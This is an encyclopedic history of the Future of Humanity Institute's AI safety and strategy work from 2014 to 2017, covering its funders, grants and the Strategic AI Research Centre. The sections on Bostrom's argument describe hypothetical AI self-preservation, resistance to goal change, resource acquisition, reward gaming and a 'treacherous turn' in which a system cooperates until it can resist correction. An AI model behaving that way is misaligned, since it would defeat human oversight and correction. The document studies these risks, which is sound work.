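# The Future of Humanity Institute's expansion into AI safety and AI strategy, 2014–2017

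## What was the Future of Humanity Institute, and how had it come to work on AI by 2014?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied the long-term prospects of humankind. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024. It belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy but also drew staff from computer science, mathematics and economics. In its first years FHI worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement, meaning the use of drugs and other technology to improve people's minds and bodies. By 2014, when Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence*, artificial intelligence had become one of its main subjects.

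### A three-year project

FHI's initial funding came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had turned to writing about the future of technology. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history, and a small part of it paid for FHI. According to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), Bostrom, then a postdoctoral fellow in the philosophy faculty, heard of Martin's plans from a colleague and made a case to the university's development office. Institute lore has it that Bostrom and Martin also sat next to each other at a dinner, but Bostrom remembers no single turning point. FHI's grant was enough to fund a few people for three years.

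Extensions kept the institute going after that. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) puts the first round of Martin funding at £1.3 million, spread over 2006 to 2012. Anders Sandberg was one of the first people Bostrom hired, and he warns that his history is an insider's and not free of bias. By his account, FHI in its early years had three salaried researchers besides the director, and they felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic. They did some of the work for the income. The largest early project, ENHANCE, ran from 2006 to 2008 on European Union money, and FHI's share of it dealt with improving memory, attention and other mental abilities.

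The group was also developing a second subject, existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Bostrom had written on it before FHI existed. In 2008 the institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks, and Bostrom co-edited a book of the same name that covered AI as one of several topics.

A third strand concerned method, since nobody can learn about extinction by counting past cases. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg, for example, studied cases where experts assign a tiny probability to a disaster, such as a particle accelerator destroying the planet. The chance that the experts have made a mistake in their theory or calculations may well be larger than the probability they report, so the reported figure is less reassuring than it looks. FHI's researchers later took much the same approach to AI, taking unlikely-sounding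 events seriously and asking how far anyone is entitled to rule them out.

### The turn to artificial intelligence

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk in general. By Sandberg's account, the chapter on AI grew too long, and over the next few years it became the whole book. Meanwhile the staff were losing interest in enhancement. By 2010 they had come to think that its likely effects over the coming years were small compared with those of AI or a global catastrophe.

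The first FHI conference devoted to AI, the Winter Intelligence Conference, took place in Oxford in January 2011. Demis Hassabis spoke there for the newly founded DeepMind, and an early manuscript of Bostrom's book circulated among the participants. The organisers also handed out a questionnaire, and *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports the 35 replies, a response rate of about 41 per cent. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050. Many individual respondents put substantial weight on both extremely good and extremely bad results. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results with "a large grain of salt" because the sample was small and self-selected.

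Later in 2011 the Oxford Martin School, which administered Martin's gift, opened a programme on the impacts of future technology, with Bostrom as director. The programme brought a further £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014. Stuart Armstrong joined FHI as a research fellow in September 2011, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, and Daniel Dewey followed in 2012. Sandberg describes both as technical AI safety researchers. AI safety here means technical research on making AI systems behave as intended, including during training.

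So the technical work was under way two to three years before the book came out, and some of it was older. Armstrong had written an FHI report in 2010 on "utility indifference", which means designing a system so that certain facts about the world do not affect its choices. In 2012 Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom published a paper on "oracle" AI, a system that its makers keep isolated and use only to answer questions. In November 2013 FHI hosted a week-long mathematics workshop led by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group with the same concerns. This technical work consisted of arguments and formal proposals about machines that did not exist, and involved no experiments.

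The people involved knew this was a weakness. In December 2012 FHI held a second Winter Intelligence conference, on the impacts and risks of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's). It ran jointly with the annual meeting of researchers trying to build such systems, and most of the roughly 150 people at that meeting stayed for FHI's part. In the call for papers, the organisers asked, among other things, how to keep standards up in a "non-experimental academic field". They accepted 11 of the 39 submissions. In one of the papers, Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh reviewed five famous predictions about AI and found them poor, especially the optimistic ones.

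Vincent Müller, who organised the academic side with Bostrom, wrote in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014) that work on the subject was in danger of looking "more like theological speculation than like science or analytic philosophy". He worried in particular that most proposals for controlling a superintelligent machine assume it will be an agent with goals, roughly as a person is. If it is not, much of the analysis would not apply. Bostrom's book relies heavily on that assumption.

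### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that far exceeds human ability in almost all domains. The idea behind how one might arise is much older than FHI. In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all intellectual activities could design a better machine, which could then design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints the passage.

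Bostrom modelled the speed at which a system improves as the effort going into it ("optimization power") divided by how hard further improvement is ("recalcitrance"). Human engineers supply the effort at first. After a crossover point, the system supplies most of it, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. Progress then speeds up unless recalcitrance rises just as fast. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate transition likely enough to plan for, though he did not rule out a slow one. In a fast transition, a single project might get so far ahead of the others that its system could impose its goals on the world, whatever those goals were.

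Bostrom argued that a machine that clever would not necessarily have good goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), the paper behind the book's seventh chapter, had already set out his reason, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (what an agent pursues for its own sake). Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and that skill can serve any end, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. There are exceptions at the extremes, since a very dim system may have no room for complicated goals, and a clever one with an urgent desire to be stupid would soon lose its intelligence.

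A machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it needs to fully grasp moral facts. Bostrom can therefore answer the objection that a really intelligent being would see that counting sand is pointless, or that harming people is wrong, without denying that moral facts exist or that they move anyone who fully grasps them. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), defended a narrower version of the thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in this universe, both as mathematical idealisations and as physically possible machines.

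All this concerns what could exist. Bostrom says little about what engineers are likely to build, beyond his judgement that a machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi is probably easier to make than one whose goal is human welfare.

If someone built the pi machine, avoiding shutdown would serve its goal, because it would calculate no more digits once switched off. Keeping that goal would serve it too, because a machine given a different goal would stop calculating pi. More computers would let it calculate more digits. None of this requires the machine to fear death or be greedy, and the same reasoning applies to almost any other final goal. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. Besides self-preservation, stable goals and resources, Bostrom also lists better reasoning and better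 technology. The underlying idea came from Stephen Omohundro, who had published two papers on it in 2008.

A modest goal does not obviously help. An agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then go on acquiring resources to keep checking that there were 32. Bostrom says it would do so only if checking did not sacrifice anything it valued more and resources were easy to acquire, which they may not be when rivals of similar power also want them. He adds that an agent might have good reason to change its own goals, for instance to make its promises believable to others.

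Together, the two theses point to a problem that ordinary testing may not catch. In an excerpt from the book, which circulates as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* (2014), Bostrom imagines researchers who test a promising system in a closed environment and find that it becomes more cooperative as it gets smarter. A system with bad goals would have reason to behave this way while it was too weak to resist correction. Bostrom calls the moment it stops cooperating the treacherous turn. The early cooperation need not be deceptive. A system with the goal of making its sponsor happy might do so for years by being useful, until it became capable enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably.

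This is the control problem, the problem of ensuring that an AI system more capable than its makers does what they intend. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs the argument premise by premise and concludes, more guardedly than many newspaper versions, that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility and that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of one.

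### Rewards and policies

Much of FHI's later technical work dealt with reinforcement learning, a method of training in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Teaching a dog to fetch slippers works in a similar way. The dog is the agent, and it tries various actions, such as barking, lying down or picking up a slipper. The owner rewards it with a biscuit when it brings a slipper, and over time the dog learns to repeat what has earned biscuits. The rule by which an agent chooses its next action is called a policy. A software agent's reward is a number, and training adjusts the agent's policy to increase the total it receives over time.

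If the dog finds out that it can fetch the slippers again after dragging them back to the bedroom, it will spend the evening doing that. It has learned well by the only standard in its training, which took no account of the owner's wish for warm feet. With a dog this is a nuisance, and the owner can put the biscuits away. The control problem arises when an agent is capable enough to stop its owner from withholding the reward.

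### Reception

The book was a New York Times bestseller. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter, calling AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (quoted in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*), and in 2015 he paid for a round of AI safety grants. Bill Gates also praised the book. According to Ough, Sam Altman, who had recently taken charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on the topic. These endorsements did a lot for FHI's standing, but they are not evidence for or against the book's argument, and the reviews are a better guide to that.

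In *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Miles Brundage judged that Bostrom had shown the risks could no longer be ignored. Brundage was sympathetic, and had written a paper for the 2012 Oxford conference, but his review gives a fair hearing to people who doubted the intelligence explosion. The economist Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate, held that intelligence is a large collection of separate skills with "no one place to improve it", so one project was unlikely to outpace the rest of the world. Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology speeds up its progress, which counts against a model where effort drives speed. The machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that growing complexity might limit machines' progress as it limits people's.

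These objections concern whether any one system would get far enough ahead for its goals to decide everyone's future. They do not refute orthogonality or instrumental convergence. If many systems improve side by side and fairly slowly, people have time to find and fix faults, and can survive a badly specified goal. Bostrom's argument for catastrophe therefore depends most on the claim about speed, and in 2014 there was little evidence for or against that claim. Davis (2014), a computer scientist at New York University, instead denied that ethical behaviour is especially difficult to build into a machine.

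Brundage was less impressed by the closing chapters, where Bostrom turns from the technology to the society around it. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, and developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Brundage found the first recommendation hard to disagree with and the second worthy, but thought neither offered much practical guidance. For instance, he thought they left open how competing companies would come to invest in one another's AI projects. FHI called research on such questions AI strategy, the study of how politics, competition and policy shape the development of advanced AI. From 2017, much of this work was usually called AI governance, which covers the norms, policies and institutions that steer AI.

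## Who paid for the expansion, and on what terms?

In April 2014, three months before *Superintelligence* came out, FHI had no guaranteed grant income beyond April 2016. It spent about £700,000 a year and employed nine researchers, two project managers and an administrator. Two large projects brought in more than 80 per cent of its money, and the one that paid Bostrom's salary would end in August 2015. These figures come from *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014), in which Nick Beckstead, a research fellow at FHI, interviewed Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed the institute day to day.

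The two projects were almost certainly the Oxford Martin School's programme on future technology and a collaboration with the reinsurance company Amlin. Sandberg estimated that the Martin School supplied 60 per cent of FHI's funding up to 2016, and Amlin and private donors about 20 per cent each. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers who all rely on the same imperfect catastrophe models might all get into trouble at once. Sandberg thought the research useful but not a natural fit for FHI. In 2014, according to Beckstead, only Bostrom and Daniel Dewey could work almost entirely on what they thought most important, and a private donor, Alexander Tamas, was paying for Dewey's post.

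In September 2014 Dewey appealed for donations on the web forum LessWrong. In *The Future of Humanity Institute Could Make Use of Your Money* (Dewey, 2014), he wrote that many people misunderstood FHI's finances and that being part of an ancient university "does not guarantee funding or long-term stability". Within a year FHI had several new funders.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
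| 2006–2012 | James Martin, through the Oxford Martin School | £1.3m | Starting and running FHI |
| 2012–2014 | Oxford Martin School | £1.2m, plus £225,000 from a private donor | Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin | £0.9m | Systemic risk in insurance |
| Before 2016 | Private donors | £760,000 | Various |
| July 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1,500,000 | AI strategy centre shared with Cambridge |
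| July 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $227,212 | Owain Evans's work on inferring human preferences |
| July 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $119,670 | Owen Cotton-Barratt's work on priorities in AI safety |
| August 2015 | European Research Council | €2m | Decisions about speculative catastrophic threats |
| December 2015 | Leverhulme Trust | Unannounced share of £10m | Oxford's part in the Centre for the Future of Intelligence |
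| September 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $115,652 | A biosecurity researcher, Piers Millett |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1,620,452 | Reserves and junior staff |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | Up to £13,428,434 | AI, biosecurity, long-term strategy and training |

The Martin School, Amlin and private donors together gave FHI a little over £4 million over about ten years. The 2018 award was worth up to three times as much.

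### Musk's gift and the 2015 grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run organisation in Boston, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Bostrom spoke there, and one of the participants was Elon Musk, who had recommended Bostrom's book the year before. On 15 January Musk promised FLI $10 million for research. Most of the money would go to technical work and the rest to fields such as economics, law and policy, according to FHI's counterpart at Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015).

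The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had also published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial", and the founders of DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft had signed it. Musk gave this as the reason for his gift: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." FLI quoted him in *$11M AI safety research program launched*, its announcement of the winners that July.

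FLI set aside $6 million for a first round and invited applications for research projects and for centres working on policy and forecasting. Nearly 300 applicants sent in short proposals. Reviewers asked some of them for full proposals, and a panel met in late June and chose 37 for awards. Dewey helped FLI administer the competition.

The panel could fund that many because a second funder had joined. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, had read the first-round proposals with help from Dario Amodei, later the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. It concluded that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded, and it added $1,186,000. According to Open Philanthropy's account of the grant, FLI had to pay out Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. One-year projects would draw only on the first year's money and leave the later years' money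 unused. Open Philanthropy's contribution got around this limit, and some applicants agreed to spread their projects over a longer period.

FLI also capped overheads, the share a university takes for its own running costs, at 15 per cent, and told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy suspected that this pressure on budgets had put off some strong applicants and partly explained why the winners included so little work on deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI.

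The Future of Life Institute put the total at about $7 million when it announced the awards, but its later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. About $1.8 million, roughly a quarter, went to projects led by FHI researchers. Most of that was a $1.5 million grant to Bostrom to set up what became the Strategic AI Research Centre. It was the only grant for a centre. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes this grant as £1 million to FHI and CSER jointly, so FHI did not have all of it to spend.

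Owain Evans's $227,212 was for work on AI systems that learn what people want from what they do. Existing algorithms relied on the assumption that people always choose the best action open to them, which would imply that someone who puts off a tax return until midnight prefers doing it then. Evans proposed algorithms that allow for impulsiveness, inconsistency and limited planning ability, and planned to check the algorithms' conclusions against people's own judgements. *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (Kumar, 2016) gives his job title as FHI-Amlin research fellow, which suggests that the insurer was still paying for some of FHI's AI work.

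Owen Cotton-Barratt asked how the field should divide its effort, given that nobody knew when human-level AI would arrive or how it would work. Direct work on safety made more sense if it was coming soon, while theory and training new researchers might do more good if it was decades away, though people are poor at guessing which distant problems will matter. *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016) describes a plan to quantify these considerations and turn them into advice for funders and policymakers. The Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* lists the $119,670 grant under the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity where Cotton-Barratt was director of research, so FHI itself received less than the $1.8 million.

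A year and a half into the programme, Open Philanthropy reviewed the results. It thought 13 of the 37 projects were either especially likely to help the field grow or promising enough that it might have funded them itself. It was less enthusiastic about the six projects on policy and strategy, which it had looked at only briefly and probably would not have funded directly. Open Philanthropy did not name the six, but FHI's awards may well have been among them, since Bostrom's centre and Cotton-Barratt's model both dealt with strategy.

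### European and British research money

The European Research Council gave Bostrom €2 million in August 2015 for a project that only partly concerned AI. The project sought a better approach than the precautionary principle, under which people hold back from a possibly disastrous technology until science has settled whether it is safe. Bostrom objected that the research needed to settle this can itself be dangerous, as with experiments in altering the climate. The Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) lists machine intelligence as one of three case studies, alongside geoengineering and biotechnology that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

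In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust gave £10 million over ten years for the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which Cambridge led, with Oxford as one of three partners. Neither the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) nor *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) states Oxford's share.

### A smaller share of a larger field

The rest of the field was growing faster than FHI. In *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, Farquhar (2017) added up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. He counted $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. The total rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and he forecast $10.5 million for 2017. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had such a programme.

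By his estimates, FHI accounted for about $0.8 million in 2014, a little under half of the total. In 2016, FHI and its joint centre with Cambridge spent about $1.2 million, less than a fifth of that year's total. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent $1.75 million that year, and Google DeepMind spent about $1 million on three or four researchers, most of whom arrived near the end of the year.

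Sebastian Farquhar, who worked with FHI on policy, warned that his figures for companies were very rough. He assumed that each researcher cost a company $300,000 a year, whereas a researcher at FHI had cost £77,000 (about $130,000) in 2014, including travel and administration. The same person would therefore count as more than twice as much spending at DeepMind as at FHI, so FHI probably had a larger share of the field's people than of its money. Farquhar also left out ordinary computer science that might prove useful for safety.

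FHI was still by far the largest group in AI strategy. The few others, including a new team at Yale, were small and paid their members little or nothing. Strategy budgets grew by about 20 per cent in 2016, while the field's total budget doubled. Farquhar also pointed out that the academic grants then supporting FHI and the FLI grant-holders would end in 2018, "potentially creating a funding cliff".

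### The 2017 grant

In March 2017, a month after Farquhar's warning, Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1,620,452, then worth $1,995,425. The grant was for general support, so unlike most academic grants, it was not tied to a single research project. Open Philanthropy (2017) put FHI's yearly income and spending at about £1 million each. FHI planned to add £1 million of the grant to its unrestricted reserves, raising them from about £327,000, or about four months of spending, to £1.327 million, or about sixteen months. It planned to spend the remaining £620,000 or so on junior staff, enough to fund roughly eight researcher-years at the 2014 cost.

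Money to hold in reserve was useful to FHI because academic grants arrive in large, irregular amounts, and a funder may take months to decide on an application. Without reserves, FHI could offer a candidate a job only on condition that a pending application succeeded, and a good candidate might not wait. It also could not promise current staff that their salaries would continue if one grant ended before the next began.

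FHI had already run into both problems. Around the end of 2012 it advertised a post and found four people it wanted, but could afford only one. It hired a second a year later, and another organisation hired a third. By April 2014 its reserves were down to about £100,000, after it had used some of them to pay two researchers who were between grants.

Sources differ slightly on the size of the 2017 grant. Sandberg rounds it to £1.6 million, while FHI's first-quarter update (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017) gives "roughly £1.7m". FHI may have included the earlier grant for Millett's post, which Timelines Wiki lists as $115,652. Open Philanthropy treated the two grants as parts of one decision, and together they come to about £1.7 million. FHI expected to spend £1.3 million in 2017 and thought its funds and pledges would last until early 2020, allowing for three new hires.

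Beckstead, by then at Open Philanthropy, investigated the grant. He considered *Superintelligence* FHI's most significant output and the best strategic analysis to date of the risks from advanced AI. More work from Bostrom was one of the main benefits he hoped for. He also valued FHI's collaboration with DeepMind and the breadth of its researchers, who shared the values of effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited money and time. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable record on AI strategy.

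The funder had four reservations:

- Junior researchers worked without much attention from a senior scientist, and might have chosen better projects or carried them out better with more guidance.
- Much of FHI's most influential work was Bostrom's own. Bostrom already had funding and gave junior staff little supervision, so extra money might bring much less than a proportional increase in results.
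- FHI had little experience of policy analysis or advocacy.
- Its technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology was "somewhat limited", which could damage its credibility or lead it to miss important points.

The second reservation is in tension with the case for the grant. If Bostrom already had funding, and the new money was for reserves and for junior staff who saw little of him, it is hard to see how the grant would make him much more productive. The case for the reserves was stronger, because FHI had lost people for lack of them. Open Philanthropy expected recent and forthcoming hires to help with machine learning.

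The assessment was only partly independent, since Beckstead had worked at FHI until November 2014 and FHI staff reviewed the text before publication. Still, it was franker than most funders' assessments of organisations they have just decided to support, and Beckstead's experience at FHI put him in a good position to notice who was supervising whom.

### The 2018 award

Open Philanthropy's next award removed the immediate worry about money. The University of Oxford's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* called it the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. Open Philanthropy later revised the amount several times, and lists a maximum of £13,428,434 over three years. The largest parts were for a training programme under Cotton-Barratt, biosecurity researchers, and the Governance of AI Program, which the 2017 grant had already helped to fund.

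Only £6 million of the award came up front, and the rest depended on FHI's success in hiring. According to Sandberg, a large part of the money remained unspent because the faculty had little administrative capacity to hire and later froze hiring.

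## What was the Strategic AI Research Centre shared by Oxford and Cambridge?

On 1 July 2015, FLI announced its awards, by far the largest of which was $1.5 million for a research centre that FHI would share with CSER in Cambridge. The centre's purpose was to work out what governments and companies should do about superhuman AI before anyone could build it. Bostrom applied for a "Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy", according to Kumar's *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (2016). The Oxford Martin School dropped "Policy" from the name when it reported the award in *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015), and FHI eventually settled on Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, or SAIRC.

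### Policy before the technology

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered two kinds of grant in its call for proposals. A project grant, of up to about $500,000, would pay for a small group to do one piece of research. A centre grant, of about $500,000 to $1.5 million, would set up a research centre, which could span several universities and pass money on to other researchers. FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) required centres to work on AI policy, including forecasting. FLI wanted them to map the possible policies, from binding global rules to guidelines within one organisation, and to decide how to judge them, for example by whether inspectors could verify and enforce a policy, or whether it lowered the risk without holding up useful technology. The centres then had to find out which policies did best, which FLI expected to be most of the work because it meant forecasting in detail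 how AI would develop under each policy.

Bostrom's award was at the top of the range. FLI had expected to spend very roughly a fifth of its money on policy, and this centre alone received slightly more than that share.

The full proposal could run to 20 pages, but the public summary, *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, has only 190 words. It argues from the history of nuclear fission and other powerful technologies, for which policy "has often followed implementation, giving rise to catastrophic risks". Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in 1938 and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968.

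The applicants thought the same delay would be too dangerous with superintelligence. A safety strategy might take decades to put into effect, so people would have to develop it before broadly superhuman AI became feasible. They saw danger both in the technology's unprecedented capability and in "bad actors" such as irresponsible governments. The centre would therefore design and test policies while the technology was still hypothetical.

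The history of fission supports starting early, but it does not show that early policy would have been good. In 1938 nobody knew whether a bomb was practicable, so any rules written then would have rested on guesses. Researchers in 2015 were in a similar position with superhuman AI. It is also hard to see how anyone could test policies for machines that do not exist. FHI's researchers used the available substitutes, which were historical comparison, mathematical models and simulation.

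### Money and status

The University of Oxford announced that the grant would make FHI the world's largest institute working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI. By December, the Oxford Martin School was describing FHI as already the largest in *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015), although FHI was only then advertising the first posts at SAIRC.

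The claim is probably true, but it was easy to satisfy because hardly anyone else was attempting both technical and policy research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had a larger budget in 2016, but it did technical research and very little on policy.

FLI had offered centre grants for policy and forecasting, and the proposal's summary was only about policy. Oxford's announcement, however, described the work as "policy and technical research", and one of SAIRC's first posts was for a technical researcher.

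Multi-year grants from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran from 1 September 2015 to 31 August 2018, according to its *Grants Timeline* (2015), so the $1.5 million came to $500,000 a year. A researcher at FHI had cost about $130,000 in 2014, so this was enough to pay for nearly four people across the two universities. FLI sent each award to the lead applicant's institution (*Grants F.A.Q*, 2015), so Cambridge's share presumably passed through Oxford. Neither Oxford nor the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk said how the two would divide the money.

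The three-year funding was also less secure than it looked, because FLI received its own money year by year and so issued "multi-year" grants as a series of one-year grants. This was awkward for a new centre that had to recruit. Open Philanthropy concluded, partly from what grant-holders told it, that the arrangement made it harder for them to plan posts and get university approval for those posts.

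### Leaders and posts

Bostrom was SAIRC's director, though *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), described him and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as leading it together. Before SAIRC was set up, Ó hÉigeartaigh had already managed FHI and helped to start CSER, where he became the first executive director.

Most of SAIRC was in Oxford. FHI advertised the three fellowships and hosted both workshops that it later reported to FLI. The online directory entry *Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre AI Hubs* (mindmaps.femtech.health), which seems to reproduce FHI's own description of the centre, begins with "FHI houses". Cambridge's visible contributions were Ó hÉigeartaigh and CSER's help with workshops. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* that CSER would hire a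 postdoctoral researcher in AI policy the following spring, but did not say whether SAIRC would pay for the post.

The three Oxford fellowships were for quite different people. *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!* (Conn, 2015) advertised them on 8 December 2015, with a deadline of noon on 6 January 2016.

- **AI.** FHI wanted a computer scientist, mathematician or statistician who could improve on existing proposals for solving the control problem. The fellow would need to know current machine learning research and the main groups in universities and industry. Someone very strong in machine learning or mathematics could apply without any experience of AI safety, if willing to switch.
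- **AI policy.** This fellow would assess the social, economic and strategic effects of future technologies and analyse the options for dealing with them. FHI suggested a background in economics, political science, another social science or risk analysis.
- **AI strategy.** The third fellow would study technologies that were possible in theory but not yet developed, judge how plausible they were, and work out how they might affect the development of AI. FHI asked for outstanding analytical ability and left the academic discipline open.

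A fourth post in the same advertisement belonged to Bostrom's European project on catastrophic threats.

By the summer of 2016 FHI had filled two of SAIRC's three posts. Jan Leike became machine learning research fellow and Miles Brundage became policy research fellow. Leike soon moved to DeepMind and stayed affiliated with FHI only as a research associate. FHI's *Annual Review 2016* lists no strategy fellow among that year's hires. Brundage therefore seems to have been the only one of the three intended fellows still in post at the start of 2017.

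Oxford and Cambridge founded SAIRC in 2015, and its work began in 2016. Sources disagree about when it began. FLI gives 2015, in an article that it added to Kumar's page in about 2018, while Sandberg gives 2016. The grant period started in September 2015, and by December the centre had two leaders and three vacancies. Its first fellows arrived in 2016, and the first papers and workshops that FHI credited to it date from the same year.

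### What FHI reported after a year

At the end of September 2016 Kumar publicly reported that the centre's first-year work consisted of three papers, two workshops and eight continuing projects. All three papers are dated April 2016. Bostrom wrote about how openly AI developers should share their work, and Toby Ord drafted a study of how the atomic bomb was developed, with lessons for AI. Stuart Armstrong and DeepMind's Laurent Orseau wrote "Safely Interruptible Agents", about interrupting a learning agent without it learning from the interruptions. Neither Leike nor Brundage helped write any of the three papers.

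The interruptibility paper is the hardest to credit to SAIRC. Armstrong held a fellowship from the Alexander Tamas Initiative on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning, named after the donor who had paid for Dewey's post, and Orseau worked for DeepMind. In its annual review, FHI described the paper as part of its collaboration with DeepMind and did not connect it with SAIRC. The directory entry also lists "our recent paper with DeepMind" as an example of FHI's previous work. The paper is also technical, whereas FLI had asked for policy work.

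FHI told FLI which of the centre's research topics Bostrom's and Ord's papers each covered. For Armstrong's paper, it mentioned only a conference presentation and "an enormous amount of media attention, with hundreds of articles" (the figure in the annual review is "over one hundred"). SAIRC may have paid for some of Armstrong's time or travel, but he and Orseau would very probably have written the paper without that money.

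Bostrom's paper has a better claim, because it deals with a real policy choice and the grant may have paid for some of his time. The project paying his salary was due to end in August 2015, just before the FLI money started, though his European grant could equally have paid for that time. Ord's study of the bomb took up the comparison on which the proposal was based, and covered secrecy, competition between states and the role of researchers in controlling what they invent. FHI reported that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had accepted it, though it was still a working draft at the end of the year.

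In its review, Open Philanthropy similarly thought it somewhat likely that at least some of FLI's six policy and strategy projects would have gone ahead without the grants.

Both workshops took place in Oxford in May 2016. The first was The Control Problem in AI, for which ten members of MIRI flew in from California for a week. Participants discussed technical ways of controlling AI, geopolitics, how the danger from AI compares with other existential risks, and whether countries might develop general AI together, as they had built the International Space Station. FHI ran the second, Policies for Responsible AI Development, with CSER over four days. It covered how to classify risks, international governance, surveillance, and what funders could do to reduce existential risk, according to the summer update from the Future of Humanity Institute (2016). Participants spent much of the workshop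 brainstorming and analysing in groups. FHI did not list a publication or a set of recommendations from either workshop.

The eight continuing projects were varied. The table's last column gives the latest status that FHI or its partners reported for 2016.

| Project | People | Position |
|---|---|---|
| What AI policy should aim for, and how to get there | Bostrom, Allan Dafoe | Working paper in December, with Carrick Flynn |
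| Warning shots, or lesser incidents that alert people to a larger danger | Andrew Snyder-Beattie | Early draft |
| Arms races in AI development | Toby Ord | Early version, which Ord had presented |
| Decision theory and logical uncertainty, with MIRI | Ben Levinstein | A joint paper on decision theory; Levinstein had left FHI |
| Technology forecasting, especially blockchain | Snyder-Beattie, Niel Bowerman, Peter McIntyre | Workshop on AI safety and blockchain in December |
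| Information hazards, or harm from spreading true information | Anders Sandberg | Draft research agenda |
| Global Politics of AI Research Group | Flynn, Dafoe | Eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | CSER and others in Cambridge | Opened in October |

The list is generous, since decision theory and blockchain have only a loose connection with AI policy and the Leverhulme Centre had a different funder. The projects involving Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, were closest to what FLI had paid for. His working paper with Bostrom and Flynn at least addressed FLI's question of how to judge a policy. None of the eight items compared policies by forecasting how AI would develop under each, which was the main task in FLI's call. Such a comparison would be early for a first-year report, but nobody on the list seems to have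 been preparing one.

SAIRC was mostly a grant, a name and a few posts. It had a logo, and a research centre at the Australian university UNSW listed it as an organisation separate from FHI and CSER. But in seven pages on its work in 2016, FHI mentioned SAIRC only twice, once for Brundage's post and once for a joint workshop on bad actors and AI planned for February 2017. FHI's people did much the same research whether or not SAIRC was paying for it. The clearest result of the grant was Brundage's post. He helped to organise the workshop and was building a mathematical model of openness in AI, which he meant to turn into a computer simulation.

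### The Leverhulme Centre

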